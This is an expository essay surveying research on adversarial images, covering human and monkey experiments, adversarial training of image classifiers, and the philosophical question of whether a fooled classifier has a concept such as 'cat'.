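In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) mostly asked people to predict the machine's answer. They were responding to a claim about "fooling images", which are patterns that a program generates from scratch to make a network confidently label them as some object. The researchers who introduced these images had called some of them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" without testing anyone. Such images have no perturbation budget because there is no original photograph to compare them with.

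Zhou and Firestone ran eight online experiments with no time limit, using 400 participants in the last and 200 in each of the others. In most experiments, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to work out those answers. The pictures included altered digits and photographs as well as fooling images. The last column of the table gives the share of participants who matched the machine more often than chance, the original paper's main measure. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated the average agreement from the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

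| Images | Options | Average agreement | Chance | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling images | Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 98% |
| The same 48 | Machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 91% |
| The same 48 | All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 88% |
| The same 48, with the question "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% | 90% |
| 8 images like television static | Which of the 8 fits a given label | 29.0% | 12.5% | 81% |
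| 100 altered handwritten digits | The nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% | 89% |
| 22 photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | Machine's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% | 87% |
| 106 computer-drawn objects with altered textures | Machine's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% | 83% |

The two measures can give very different impressions. With 48 labels to choose from, a person who matched the machine on two images out of 48 counted as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that blindfolded participants would have scored about 45% on this measure. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the machine on even half of the images.

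The average also hides large differences between images. Dujmović and colleagues found that 21 of the 48 fooling images drew agreement at or below chance when participants could choose from all the labels, while a few drew strong agreement. One of these few, labelled "chainlink fence", simply looks like a chainlink fence. In the digit experiment, according to the blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, most participants answered "8" to almost everything, and only 15% did significantly better than chance. The agreement on photographs with a noisy corner held up better, but some of those corners contain what looks like a miniature picture of the target object.

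Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In one, 200 people saw ten of the fooling images, each with the machine's label and three others. When the other three were random, people picked the machine's label 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. When the researchers instead chose alternatives that shared some visible trait with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%. For a glowing orange curve that the network called "volcano", for example, the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". With random alternatives, people had evidently been ruling out labels that did not fit the colours and outlines, whereas the network had chosen "volcano" from a thousand labels with over 99% confidence.

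They also generated new static-like images with a standard attack and asked people which of three best matched a category. People answered at chance overall, and no single image did significantly better. Their last experiment used 20 fooling images on which at least nine out of ten networks agreed. When people were offered similar-looking alternatives, they chose the networks' label less often than chance, so people don't always share a pattern that many networks share.

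Firestone reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, and the journal published the exchange. He argued that his paper had set out to refute only the claim that the images were "totally" unrecognisable. He compared this to refuting the claim that a diet does nothing, for which it is enough to show that 95% of dieters lose some weight, however little. He added that several of the critics' experiments still found agreement above chance, and that people might fail on the static-like images because of the limits of their eyes. The critics accepted that the data contradict the extreme claim, but objected to stronger wording elsewhere in Firestone's paper, which called human intuition "a surprisingly reliable guide" to machine errors.

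Firestone's diet comparison is a fair reply to the claim he was attacking. It helps less with whether these images sway people, because that depends on how much people agree with the machine, and even high agreement wouldn't show what people see. A participant who guesses that the machine labeled an image "volcano" is looking for whatever could have caused a mistake. People gave their own label only in the "What is this?" version, where they had to pick one of 48 names for a pattern that may have looked like nothing in particular.

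Zhou and Firestone did not test the most famous kind of adversarial image, such as the panda photo that a machine labels a gibbon after tiny changes. They doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in it, but suggested that this might be because the eye or the computer screen cannot resolve such tiny changes, and not because of people's concepts. Dujmović and colleagues answered that acuity cannot be the main explanation. The same program generates some fooling images that people can decipher and others that they cannot, and some attacks change only an object's colour or pose, which people see clearly and disregard.

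### Two nearly identical pictures

To test small perturbations of photographs, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a named class. Both versions stayed on the screen until the person answered. The photograph's actual subject was the same in both, so it could not guide the choice. The perturbations were made against six networks at once and could change pixel values by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 on the scale from 0 to 255.

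Each participant made 104 choices, including eight with obvious answers to catch people who were not paying attention. The table describes the three main experiments, using cats as the example. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far the share of choices in the predicted direction exceeded 50%, across all four budgets.

| Two versions of the photograph | Question | People | Lean |
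|---|---|---|---|
| A cat, perturbed to look more or less like a cat to the networks | Which is more cat-like? | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat", or with that perturbation mirrored left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? In other rounds: which is more truck-like? | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

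Each design makes up for a weakness in another. In the experiment with cat photographs, the perturbation might have just sharpened one version and blurred the other. Mirroring the perturbation keeps its strength the same, but the unmirrored version looked more distorted, and people might have chosen on that basis. The experiment with two targets rules out both explanations, because people gave different answers about the same two pictures when the question changed. Its drawback is that participants had to say which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, which hardly makes sense as a question and which they may have understood in different ways.

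People favored the predicted picture even at the smallest perturbation limit, and more strongly at larger ones. In the two-target experiment, they chose it 52% of the time when changes were limited to 2 levels. The average over all four limits implies a rate of about 57% across the three larger ones. At the smallest limit, a network that was not used to make the perturbations picked the predicted picture 85.3% of the time in the same kind of choice.

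To see what these rates mean, suppose that the perturbation settles a share q of the choices and a coin flip settles the rest. The predicted picture then wins at a rate of

q + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 + q/2

People's rate of 52% gives a q of 4%, and the network's rate of 85.3% gives a q of about 71%. On this simple model, those are the shares of choices that the smallest perturbations decided. Inattention pulls people's rate towards 50%, which explains a little of the gap, but Veerabadran and colleagues think most of it reflects real differences, such as networks learning from poorer experience.

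Participants in this study could generally still see clearly what was in the pictures, such as a vase or an omelette. When the researchers showed them single perturbed pictures and asked what was in them, they made relatively few errors, even at the largest budget of 16. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), two members of the team, write in their plain-language account, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. The study is therefore evidence of a small, specific influence on people's choices, too weak for them to notice.

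### What people respond to

If people are swayed in the same direction as the networks, the perturbations must contain something both respond to. Veerabadran and colleagues looked for it by comparing two kinds of network. Convolutional networks apply small filters across the picture, somewhat as early stages of animal vision do. Self-attention networks divide the picture into patches and relate every patch to every other, which has no obvious counterpart in the eye or the visual cortex. The two kinds of network had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet.

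Perturbations from both kinds of network swayed people, at rates of 51.5% for convolutional networks and 52.5% for self-attention networks, a difference too small to be reliable. In another experiment, 396 people saw both kinds side by side, each aimed at the same class with a perturbation budget of 16. They chose the self-attention version more often, by 10 to 13 percentage points. The researchers infer that the shared sensitivity does not require a network built like the visual system. They attribute it to higher-order statistics of natural images, meaning regularities across many pixels, such as contours, rather than overall brightness or contrast. The two kinds of picture did not detectably differ in brightness or contrast.

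Edges are a plausible cause of a small part of the effect. The self-attention perturbations tended to follow the outlines in the photograph, and an automatic edge detector found more edges in them. People also tended to prefer the pictures with stronger edges, but the correlation was only 0.16, so edges account for very little of the variation. The researchers did not add or remove edges to see whether people's choices changed. Elsayed and colleagues had informally noticed that their larger perturbations also sharpened or broke up outlines, altered textures and used dark areas.

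These results fit the view that adversarial perturbations can contain real features of the target class, since a quirk of one network would be unlikely to make people more likely to call an omelette cat-like. But both groups built their perturbations against several networks at once, which favours patterns the networks share. Nakkiran's images were built to fool one network and leave ten others unaffected, so they would probably not sway people at all.

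### Do people ever see the wrong object?

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) gives the clearest report of outright error. It found that common attacks against leading networks produce images that people misclassify too, and contrasts this with the finding that people given enough time generally resist small perturbations. It describes the problem as a mismatch between the label people give and the label used to score the network. On that description, the attack may have changed what the picture shows. If so, a person who gives a different label is not mistaken, and the network may not be either.

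The same difficulty affects any attempt to show that people with unlimited time misperceive an adversarial image. Researchers usually decide what a picture shows by asking people. If people who look for as long as they like say that an altered photograph of a cat shows a dog, little supports the claim that it still shows a cat, except that the original photograph was of one. Elsayed and colleagues anticipated this problem and wrote that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will need a better standard of truth than human labels. The problem does not arise with brief exposure, because people can correct a mistaken first impression by looking longer.

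Newer studies have mostly not repeated the side-by-side test. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses images that lie close to a network's border between two classes, such as frog and turtle. People took longer over the images on which they disagreed more. The researchers also tried to steer individual participants towards particular answers with such images, and sometimes succeeded. Someone who calls an animal halfway between the two a "turtle" is hardly misperceiving it, so this too is evidence about swayed choices rather than misperception. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) improves on the usual method by adding a "Cannot tell" button. Its researchers point out that without one, a forced choice mixes real recognition with lucky guesses once a picture has lost most of its information. Elsayed and colleagues, Zhou and Firestone, and Veerabadran and colleagues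 all made participants choose.

### How far the comparison with people goes

In the human experiments, perturbations designed for networks swayed people's judgements about what looks like a cat. People have the concept of a cat, so a system can be swayed by such perturbations and still have the concept. Anyone who treats the slightest susceptibility as proof that a classifier lacks a concept has to explain why the same reasoning does not apply to people.

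However, few critics of classifiers base their doubts on slight susceptibility. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, based theirs on confident errors across most of the altered images. A person who picks one omelette picture over another 52 times out of 100, when both plainly show omelettes, has not failed in that way. The experiments therefore do not provide an example of a system that has the concept yet fails on nearly every picture under attack, which is the combination at issue in steps 2 and 3 of the argument from image classifiers.

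The brief-exposure results come closer, because people did press the wrong button more often. Someone who mistakes a spider for a snake after seeing it for a fifteenth of a second still knows what a spider is, and can correct the mistake by looking again. An ordinary classifier gives the same wrong answer however often it processes the same picture. It could be like a person who only ever gets a glance, or like someone who never had the concept, depending on what having a concept requires.

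The objection from forced choice also applies to the networks. A classifier must divide its confidence among the labels on its list, and it has no output for "looks like a gibbon but is a panda". Zhou and Firestone point out that people can make this distinction, as when a cloud looks like a dog without appearing to be one. So the confident answer "gibbon" may overstate how closely the network's processing resembles a person's mistaken belief. This slightly narrows the gap between networks and people but does not remove it. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave the network the same two-way choice, it still followed the perturbation far more often than people did.

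The people in these experiments also faced an easier test than networks usually do, because every perturbation was made for other systems and then shown to people. Attacks transferred this way are weaker even between networks, as in Nakkiran's replication. The 52% figure for people is therefore a lower limit on how far a small perturbation could sway them, and nobody knows the worst case. Images made with robust classifiers also influence people, but Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) caution in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that such transfer may need only a partial match between people and the network.

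None of these experiments tested whether adversarial images can change what people care about. Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility that a perturbation could make a face seem more trustworthy, but they tested only judgements about objects such as cats, bottles and clocks.

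## Does training against attack make a classifier see as people do?

Small perturbations that completely change an ordinary classifier's answer hardly affect people, presumably because people rely little on the patterns involved. Adversarial training penalizes a classifier for relying on those patterns. If that makes it use the shapes and textures that people use, its concepts might become more like ours. Experiments on people and monkeys partly support this, but robust classifiers still sort many pictures differently from people.

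### Training on the worst picture found

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. They wrote it as a problem with two levels:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner level is an ordinary attack, limited to changes δ within the perturbation budget. At the outer level, the trainer looks for parameters that keep the loss under the worst such attack small on average. With the usual loss, if the worst value for a picture is below 0.69, the correct label keeps more than half of the confidence under any attack within the budget.

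Nobody can try every allowed change, so researchers approximate the inner level with a search called projected gradient descent. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a common version lets each pixel value change by 8/255 and works as follows:

1. Add a random change within the budget to the photograph.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Raise each value by 2/255 where the gradient is positive and lower it by 2/255 where the gradient is negative.
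4. If a value is now more than 8/255 away from the original photograph, move it back to that limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have run ten times.

In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the correction in step 4, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The fast gradient sign method is the same search with a single large step. After the search, the trainer gives the network the altered picture with the original's correct label and adjusts the parameters as in ordinary training. If the search has found the worst picture, this lowers the worst-case loss, because a tiny change in the parameters affects the worst-case loss at the same rate as the loss on that picture. The new parameters have new weaknesses, so the trainer must repeat the search for every batch of pictures. With ten search steps, training takes about nine times as much computation.

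Step 4 has to measure the change from the original photograph. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an attack that seemed to defeat one of Fort's defences almost completely. The attackers' program ran the search up to 20 times and measured each run's change from the previous run's result, so the total change could reach 160/255 instead of 8/255. The attackers confirmed the mistake.

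A search that misses the worst picture would make a network look more robust than it is. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of the test pictures they examined. The searches ended at widely separated points, but the losses there were nearly the same. The researchers conjecture that a network trained against this search will withstand any attack that uses only gradients, but they concede that a few isolated points with a much higher loss may still exist.

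### How robust the best classifiers are

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network labels about 95% of test pictures correctly, but about 0% under an attack with a budget of 8/255. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 reached 46% under attack. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and three colleagues set a record of 73.71%, with 93.68% on unaltered pictures, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained their network on 500 million pictures, most of them computer-generated.

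On ImageNet the standard budget is half as large, 4/255. In a sample of 1,000 pictures, the best of the 21 robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues list gave the right label to 62.3% of attacked pictures and 79.7% of unaltered ones. The recent figures for attacked pictures come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that researchers use to make their results comparable. These figures are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them.

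Bartoldson and colleagues also trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the trend. They predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% on CIFAR-10, even with unlimited data and computing power. Reaching that level with present methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Researchers disagree about whether better methods will get past the predicted limit.

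To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, the researchers examined the 2,629 test pictures on which attacks had fooled their best network. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and later the originals. They labelled about 64% of the attacked versions correctly on average. If people would label the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, human accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

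The researchers then sorted the 2,629 pictures into valid and invalid ones, with the language model GPT-4 as a fourth rater. They counted a picture as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 pictures were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the human raters gave the same wrong label. An attack on a robust network can therefore succeed by changing what the picture shows, even within the standard budget.

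In a similar case, Fort reports showing a lecture audience two attacked pictures that were within the 8/255 budget and had fooled his defence. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience called a picture of a house a road and a picture of the sea a mountain, as the defence had. Two pictures and one audience's opinions are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the larger test's results.

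Invalid pictures do not explain why networks do worse than people. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed them from the test set, the network's score rose to 79.49% and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%, so the gap stayed at about 17 percentage points. The human figures are rough because only three people took part, all from the research team. They also don't measure how people would handle attacks aimed at people, since every attack in the test was aimed at the network.

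### Changing what people report seeing

Images made with ordinary classifiers moved people's choices by a few percentage points, but images made with robust classifiers can move them far more. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed altered ImageNet photographs to 119 people recruited online. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

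The researchers made the changes with four versions of the network ResNet-50, one ordinary and three robust. They limited the Euclidean length of each change, to at most 30 in most of their results. Random changes of that size do not affect what people report, and changes made with the ordinary network had little effect. With the most effective robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the researchers aimed at a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending the photograph with a picture from the target category, within the same limit, did no better than chance.

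Increasing the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference, so these answers are not just hurried mistakes. The method also worked on unrelated photographs from the internet, with people choosing the target 55% of the time. When the researchers started from random noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, although the pictures for some categories often looked unconvincing. People had to choose one of the nine categories, so some of these choices may have been best guesses about an odd picture.

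A length of 30 is large for this field. It corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels per pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255, while the ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows a length of at most 6.1. But size alone cannot explain the result, because the brief-exposure experiment by Elsayed and colleagues allowed lengths of up to 48.7, and its perturbations, made with ordinary networks, had only a small effect on people.

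Changes this large can put a new object into the picture. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, note that above a length of 20, pasting in a picture of the target is enough to fool people. If a robust network has in effect drawn a bird over a dog, someone who reports a bird is not misperceiving anything. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the network than about human error. The network has learned which changes make a picture look like a bird to people, and it finds smaller ones than simple blending does.

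The match is imperfect even here, since Gaziv and colleagues needed changes about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as a second robust network's. They did not test whether every photograph has a similarly small change that would disrupt people's answers, or whether the same changes would affect different people.

### Neurons in monkeys

Guo and colleagues looked for the same convergence inside the brain. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of a macaque, the last stage of the pathway with which monkeys and people recognise objects. Each of their 21 recording sites picked up the activity of a few neighbouring neurons. For each site they measured

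sensitivity = max over δ of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ

Here r is the response to a picture, and σ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to many unaltered pictures. Dividing by σ puts the responses of neurons and of an artificial network's units on the same scale.

The researchers had no gradient for the monkey's neurons, so they attacked a model of them. They adapted a robust network to predict the sites' responses, used it to design perturbed pictures, and showed these to the monkey. They then retrained the model on the recorded responses and repeated the cycle over six days. At the smallest perturbation length, 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold from day two to day six.

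The neurons were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those of two robust networks. Their true sensitivity may be higher, because the researchers could only attack them through an imperfect model. A change of length 2.5 could make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category, such as a dog, as strongly as to its preferred pictures. Yet people could hardly detect changes of length 1. Asked whether two pictures were identical, they were right 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

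Sensitive neurons do not necessarily lead to wrong judgements. Guo and colleagues suggest that monkeys' recognition may be less robust than people assume, or that the brain corrects individual neurons' errors by combining signals from many neurons. Their experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because it measured neural responses but did not test what the monkeys recognised.

Later experiments tried to steer neurons precisely. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) altered photographs to raise activity at chosen neural sites while leaving the other recorded sites unchanged. In three monkeys, nearly invisible changes to the photographs moved activity in the intended direction by about 2.7 standard deviations, roughly two and a half times the size of the side effects. The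 network used to design the pictures predicted stronger and more precise effects, so it only partly matched the neurons.

None of this shows that adversarial training caused the match. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one. Both predicted neurons' responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to create series of pictures meant to raise or lower a recording site's activity in even steps. In one monkey, the correlation between intended and measured activity was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, it was 0.711 and 0.308. They also made pictures that one network predicted would excite a site and the other predicted would quiet it. Only the robust network's predictions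 correlated positively with the responses to these pictures.

The comparison covers five sites per monkey, all in regions that respond to faces, but further tests support it. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that pictures made with robust networks of two designs consistently drove real neurons as intended. These pictures emphasised shapes, while those from other networks emphasised textures. According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, an abstract from 2026, networks that fail to control neurons tend to produce very fine-grained patterns. Some of these networks can still predict which pictures from other networks will drive the neurons as intended. They evidently represent what the neurons respond to, along with much that the neurons ignore, and adversarial training removes some of what the neurons ignore.

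### Pictures on which robust classifiers disagree

All these experiments take a change that a robust classifier is sensitive to and test whether a brain is sensitive to it too. Such a test can succeed even if the classifier and the person place the boundary between cats and dogs differently. Reznik and colleagues tested where the boundaries lie, using four robust ImageNet classifiers: the convolutional networks ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and the self-attention networks ViT-B and Swin-L.

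They searched for pictures on which two of these classifiers confidently disagree. With f and g for the confidence that the two classifiers assign to a label, the search minimised

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

This sum approaches zero only when the first classifier is nearly certain of class A and the second is nearly certain of class B. The researchers adjusted the input to BigGAN, a program that generates pictures resembling photographs, so the results contained object-like forms rather than the meaningless patterns that adjusting pixels directly often produces. They made three pictures for each combination of classifier pair and ordered class pair (such as lion and race car). With six classifier pairs and 56 class pairs, this gave 1,008 pictures.

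Sixty people each judged 168 of the pictures without a time limit. They chose between the two classes and rated their confidence. For comparison, the researchers predicted each person's answer from the majority answer of the nine others who had judged the same picture.

| Pictures and answers | Classifiers' agreement with people | Accuracy of other people's majority view |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures aimed at the classifier | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |
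| The same pictures, only answers rated "certain" | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% |
| Pictures aimed at two of the other three classifiers | 64.6–72.0% | Higher for all four |
| All pictures, 17 further robust classifiers | 60.7–73.2% | 85.9% |

The design does explain part of the result in the first row. The two classifiers in each pair gave opposite answers to every picture aimed at them, so each human answer agreed with exactly one of them, and the four classifiers' scores had to average 50%. No classifier stood out with real people, but one would have if it had drawn its lines where people do, because people would have sided with it against each of its three rivals. Reznik and colleagues simulated such a classifier by generating artificial human answers from each classifier's preferences in turn. The classifier that supplied the preferences scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, which would leave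 the other three with an average of about 38%.

Unclear pictures do not explain the result either. On pictures where all ten people gave the same answer, the classifiers agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. For every such picture, one of two highly robust classifiers gave an answer that no person gave.

The first row shows that a search can find many errors in each of the four robust classifiers. It doesn't show that they disagree with people about half of all pictures, because the search looked for disagreements. The pictures aimed at other classifiers give a better idea of the general difference. On those, the 17 further classifiers agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. Even this comparison may understate how often the classifiers usually agree with people, because other robust classifiers had already disagreed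 with each other about these pictures, and similar networks may share their errors.

The researchers found no reliable link between a classifier's robustness and how often it agreed with people. The 17 classifiers ranged from 38.8% to 61.4% in accuracy under AutoAttack, and with so few, the researchers could have missed a moderate link. On the confidence-sensitive measure, the two convolutional networks matched people weakly even on pictures made to attack them, but far less than people match one another.

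### Why nobody can aim such pictures at a person yet

People might also do badly on pictures designed to fool them. Reznik and colleagues mention the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each biological visual system may have its own adversarial weaknesses, and that experiments have not found them because it is so hard to tailor pictures to one individual.

This is hard because each run of the search tested 22 candidate pictures per round for up to 500 rounds, or up to 11,000 evaluations. Each evaluation gave exact probabilities, whereas a person gives one answer at a time. At five seconds per answer, a single run could take more than 15 hours, and the person's judgements might shift as they grew tired or used to the pictures.

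The six-day experiment on the macaque came closest to such a search, because the researchers kept correcting their model with new recordings. Guo and colleagues proposed a similar experiment using people's judgements. Until someone runs it, there are no human scores to compare with the four classifiers' near-chance scores, which therefore don't show that people would do better if a search were aimed at them. The comparison between 67.3% and 81.3% is fairer, because the search was aimed at neither the 17 classifiers nor the people.

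### When the picture changes and the label stays

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its answer when a picture changes slightly. A classifier that shares our concept should also change its answer, or lose confidence, when the object disappears. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Ali Borji searched for failures of this kind by reversing the usual conditions. The change had to exceed a given size, and the label had to stay the same:

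‖δ‖₂ > ε and f(x + δ) = y

On CIFAR-10, the search succeeded at every size of change tested. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept giving the correct label with almost 100% confidence as the photographs turned into coloured noise. Five people labelled 85% of the unaltered pictures correctly, but only 8% of those with a change of length 16. For most of the heavily altered pictures they pressed "Cannot tell". Random noise of the same length made the pictures just as hard for them to recognise, so the search was needed only to keep the network confident.

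Adversarial training did not help. An adversarially trained network with 45% accuracy under ordinary attacks kept its label on every picture, even at the largest size. Borji showed people only pictures made with the undefended network, so those made with the robust network may have been easier to recognise.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the problem on a larger scale. They asked how varied the pictures are to which a classifier gives a label with more than 90% confidence. They started from random noise, followed the gradient towards a class such as "cat", and stopped as soon as the confidence passed 90%. After collecting many such pictures, they estimated the number of independent directions in which the pictures vary:

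d = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the variance of the pictures along one direction. If the pictures vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, d equals k.

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. d was about 10 for real photographs of one class and about 3,060 for the pictures that an ordinary network confidently put in one class. Across 18 networks, d was lower for more robust ones, but it was still about 250 for the most robust. Most of the pictures still looked like noise to people. A network with 43% accuracy under attack produced nothing recognisable, while one with 71% produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer but not all ten classes.

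The measure depends on where the search starts. If a tiny change makes a network classify noise as a cat, the search stops almost at once and the picture keeps nearly all the variety of the original noise. A high d therefore partly reflects how close noise lies to every class. But the noise pictures do receive confident labels, and robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident about real photographs that they label correctly, so they can be more confident about noise than about a real cat. This is partly because a standard classifier has no label for "none of these".

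### What a perturbation budget leaves open

The formula for adversarial training covers only pictures within a fixed distance of ordinary photographs. Two classifiers could be perfect on all of those and still disagree about every other picture that people can recognise, including drawings, odd-looking objects and the forms that BigGAN generates. A classifier can therefore be robust within that distance without sharing a human concept. The disagreements that Reznik and colleagues found show that this gap exists in practice, though no current classifier is perfectly robust even within the distance it was trained for.

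Adversarial training makes classifiers rely more on features that affect people and monkeys, which weakens the complaint that classifiers respond only to patterns that mean nothing to us. But a critic who thinks that an ordinary classifier lacks the concept of a cat cannot take a robust classifier's resistance to small perturbations as proof that it has that concept.

A much larger budget would not solve the problem. At 8/255, more than a quarter of the CIFAR-10 pictures that fooled the best network no longer clearly showed their original class. With a larger budget, more of the altered pictures would show something else, and training would penalise the classifier for labelling them as what they now show. Reznik and colleagues suggest instead training classifiers to model what the pictures in each class look like, so that they also learn something about pictures far from any photograph. On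 small, simple pictures, such classifiers have predicted people's judgements better than ordinary ones, but nobody has yet shown the same on ImageNet, the usual test for robust classifiers.

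## Does a worst-case failure show that a classifier lacks the concept?

Quite a few people take an adversarial image as a sign that the classifier lacks the concept. This makes step 3 of the argument from image classifiers, the claim that a fooled classifier still has the concept of a cat, less persuasive than it would be if nearly everyone already accepted it.

### People who think the classifier learned something else

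In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis warns that engineers who think they have trained a program to recognise birds may have trained it to recognise a "squiggly alien set" of images that leaves out many obvious birds and includes many obvious non-birds. Davis thinks this would matter even without attackers, because the engineers would not understand what they had built. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) quotes a group of vision researchers who go as far, inferring "an astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines" from such errors.

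A milder version came up in an online debate about whether human values are fragile, meaning that a slightly wrong description of them would lose most of what matters. In response to the problem of adversarial images, one participant argued that collections of photographs are too limited to teach networks the concepts we want, so networks learn concepts that predict labels well but are not about the things we care about. The participant thereby conceded that present classifiers have different concepts from ours, but expected a system with richer data, from touch, hearing and seeing the results of its own actions, to learn roughly our concept of a tree. Another participant asked how anyone would verify that it had.

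Davis's essay also includes evidence that partly answers the worry it raises. When Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits and allowed large changes to the images, the attack deleted part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. That would change a person's answer too, so the network seems to classify digits much as people do. A commenter objected that adversarial training only makes a network rely less on particular patterns and leaves the underlying problem in place. Reznik and colleagues found disagreements between people and robust classifiers, which give this objection some support.

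### What having a concept might take

On the least demanding view, a system has the concept of a cat if it can sort ordinary cats from ordinary non-cats. A good classifier can do this even if adversarial images fool it.

Other philosophers think that having a concept requires being able to reason with it. Someone with the concept of a cat can infer that a cat is an animal, that it was once a kitten, and that painting stripes on it will not make it a tiger. A bare classifier cannot infer any of this, because it only outputs a percentage for each label. By this standard, it would lack the concept even if every attack on it failed.

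In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), the philosopher Colin Allen proposed a way to test whether an animal has a concept without relying on language. The animal must reliably tell some examples of a kind from other things, detect some of its own mistakes, and learn from them to do better. Allen argues that only an internal representation of the kind could explain such error detection. An ordinary classifier improves only while engineers supply the right labels, and afterwards it cannot detect its own mistakes. The network that labeled the panda a gibbon did so with almost complete confidence, so low confidence could not have served as a warning. The attack makes this inability obvious, but the classifier has it even when no one is attacking it.

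Adversarial images matter more if having a concept means responding to the right kind of thing, because two different concepts can apply to all the same ordinary cases. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, compares the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past emeralds cannot show which one a speaker means. Similarly, ordinary photographs cannot show whether a classifier is detecting cats or a texture that accompanies cats. An adversarial image is like an emerald after the date, because it can fit one concept but not the other.

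The classifier's history does not settle the question either. According to *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession*, many philosophers think that a person can have the concept of a natural kind, such as water, only after some contact with samples of it. The classifier has had indirect contact with cats through photographs, but it has had just as much contact with the textures that cats produce in those photographs.

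### The patient who thought he had arthritis in his thigh

The philosopher Tyler Burge gave the best-known example of someone who has a concept but misapplies it. A man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that it stiffens his joints and hurts his wrists and fingers. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh, which is impossible because arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. When his doctor corrects him, he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh, as a review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews recounts. It is natural to say that he was wrong about arthritis, and he had to have the concept to be wrong about it.

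Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where people also use the word "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. According to a handout in the MIT Open Learning Library, Burge concludes that the man there has few or no beliefs about arthritis, because the word means something else there. So a person's concepts depend partly on how other people use words. Most philosophers rejected this view at first, but few denied it by the early 21st century, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*. Some critics still hold that the patient had his own concept, which included ailments of the thigh.

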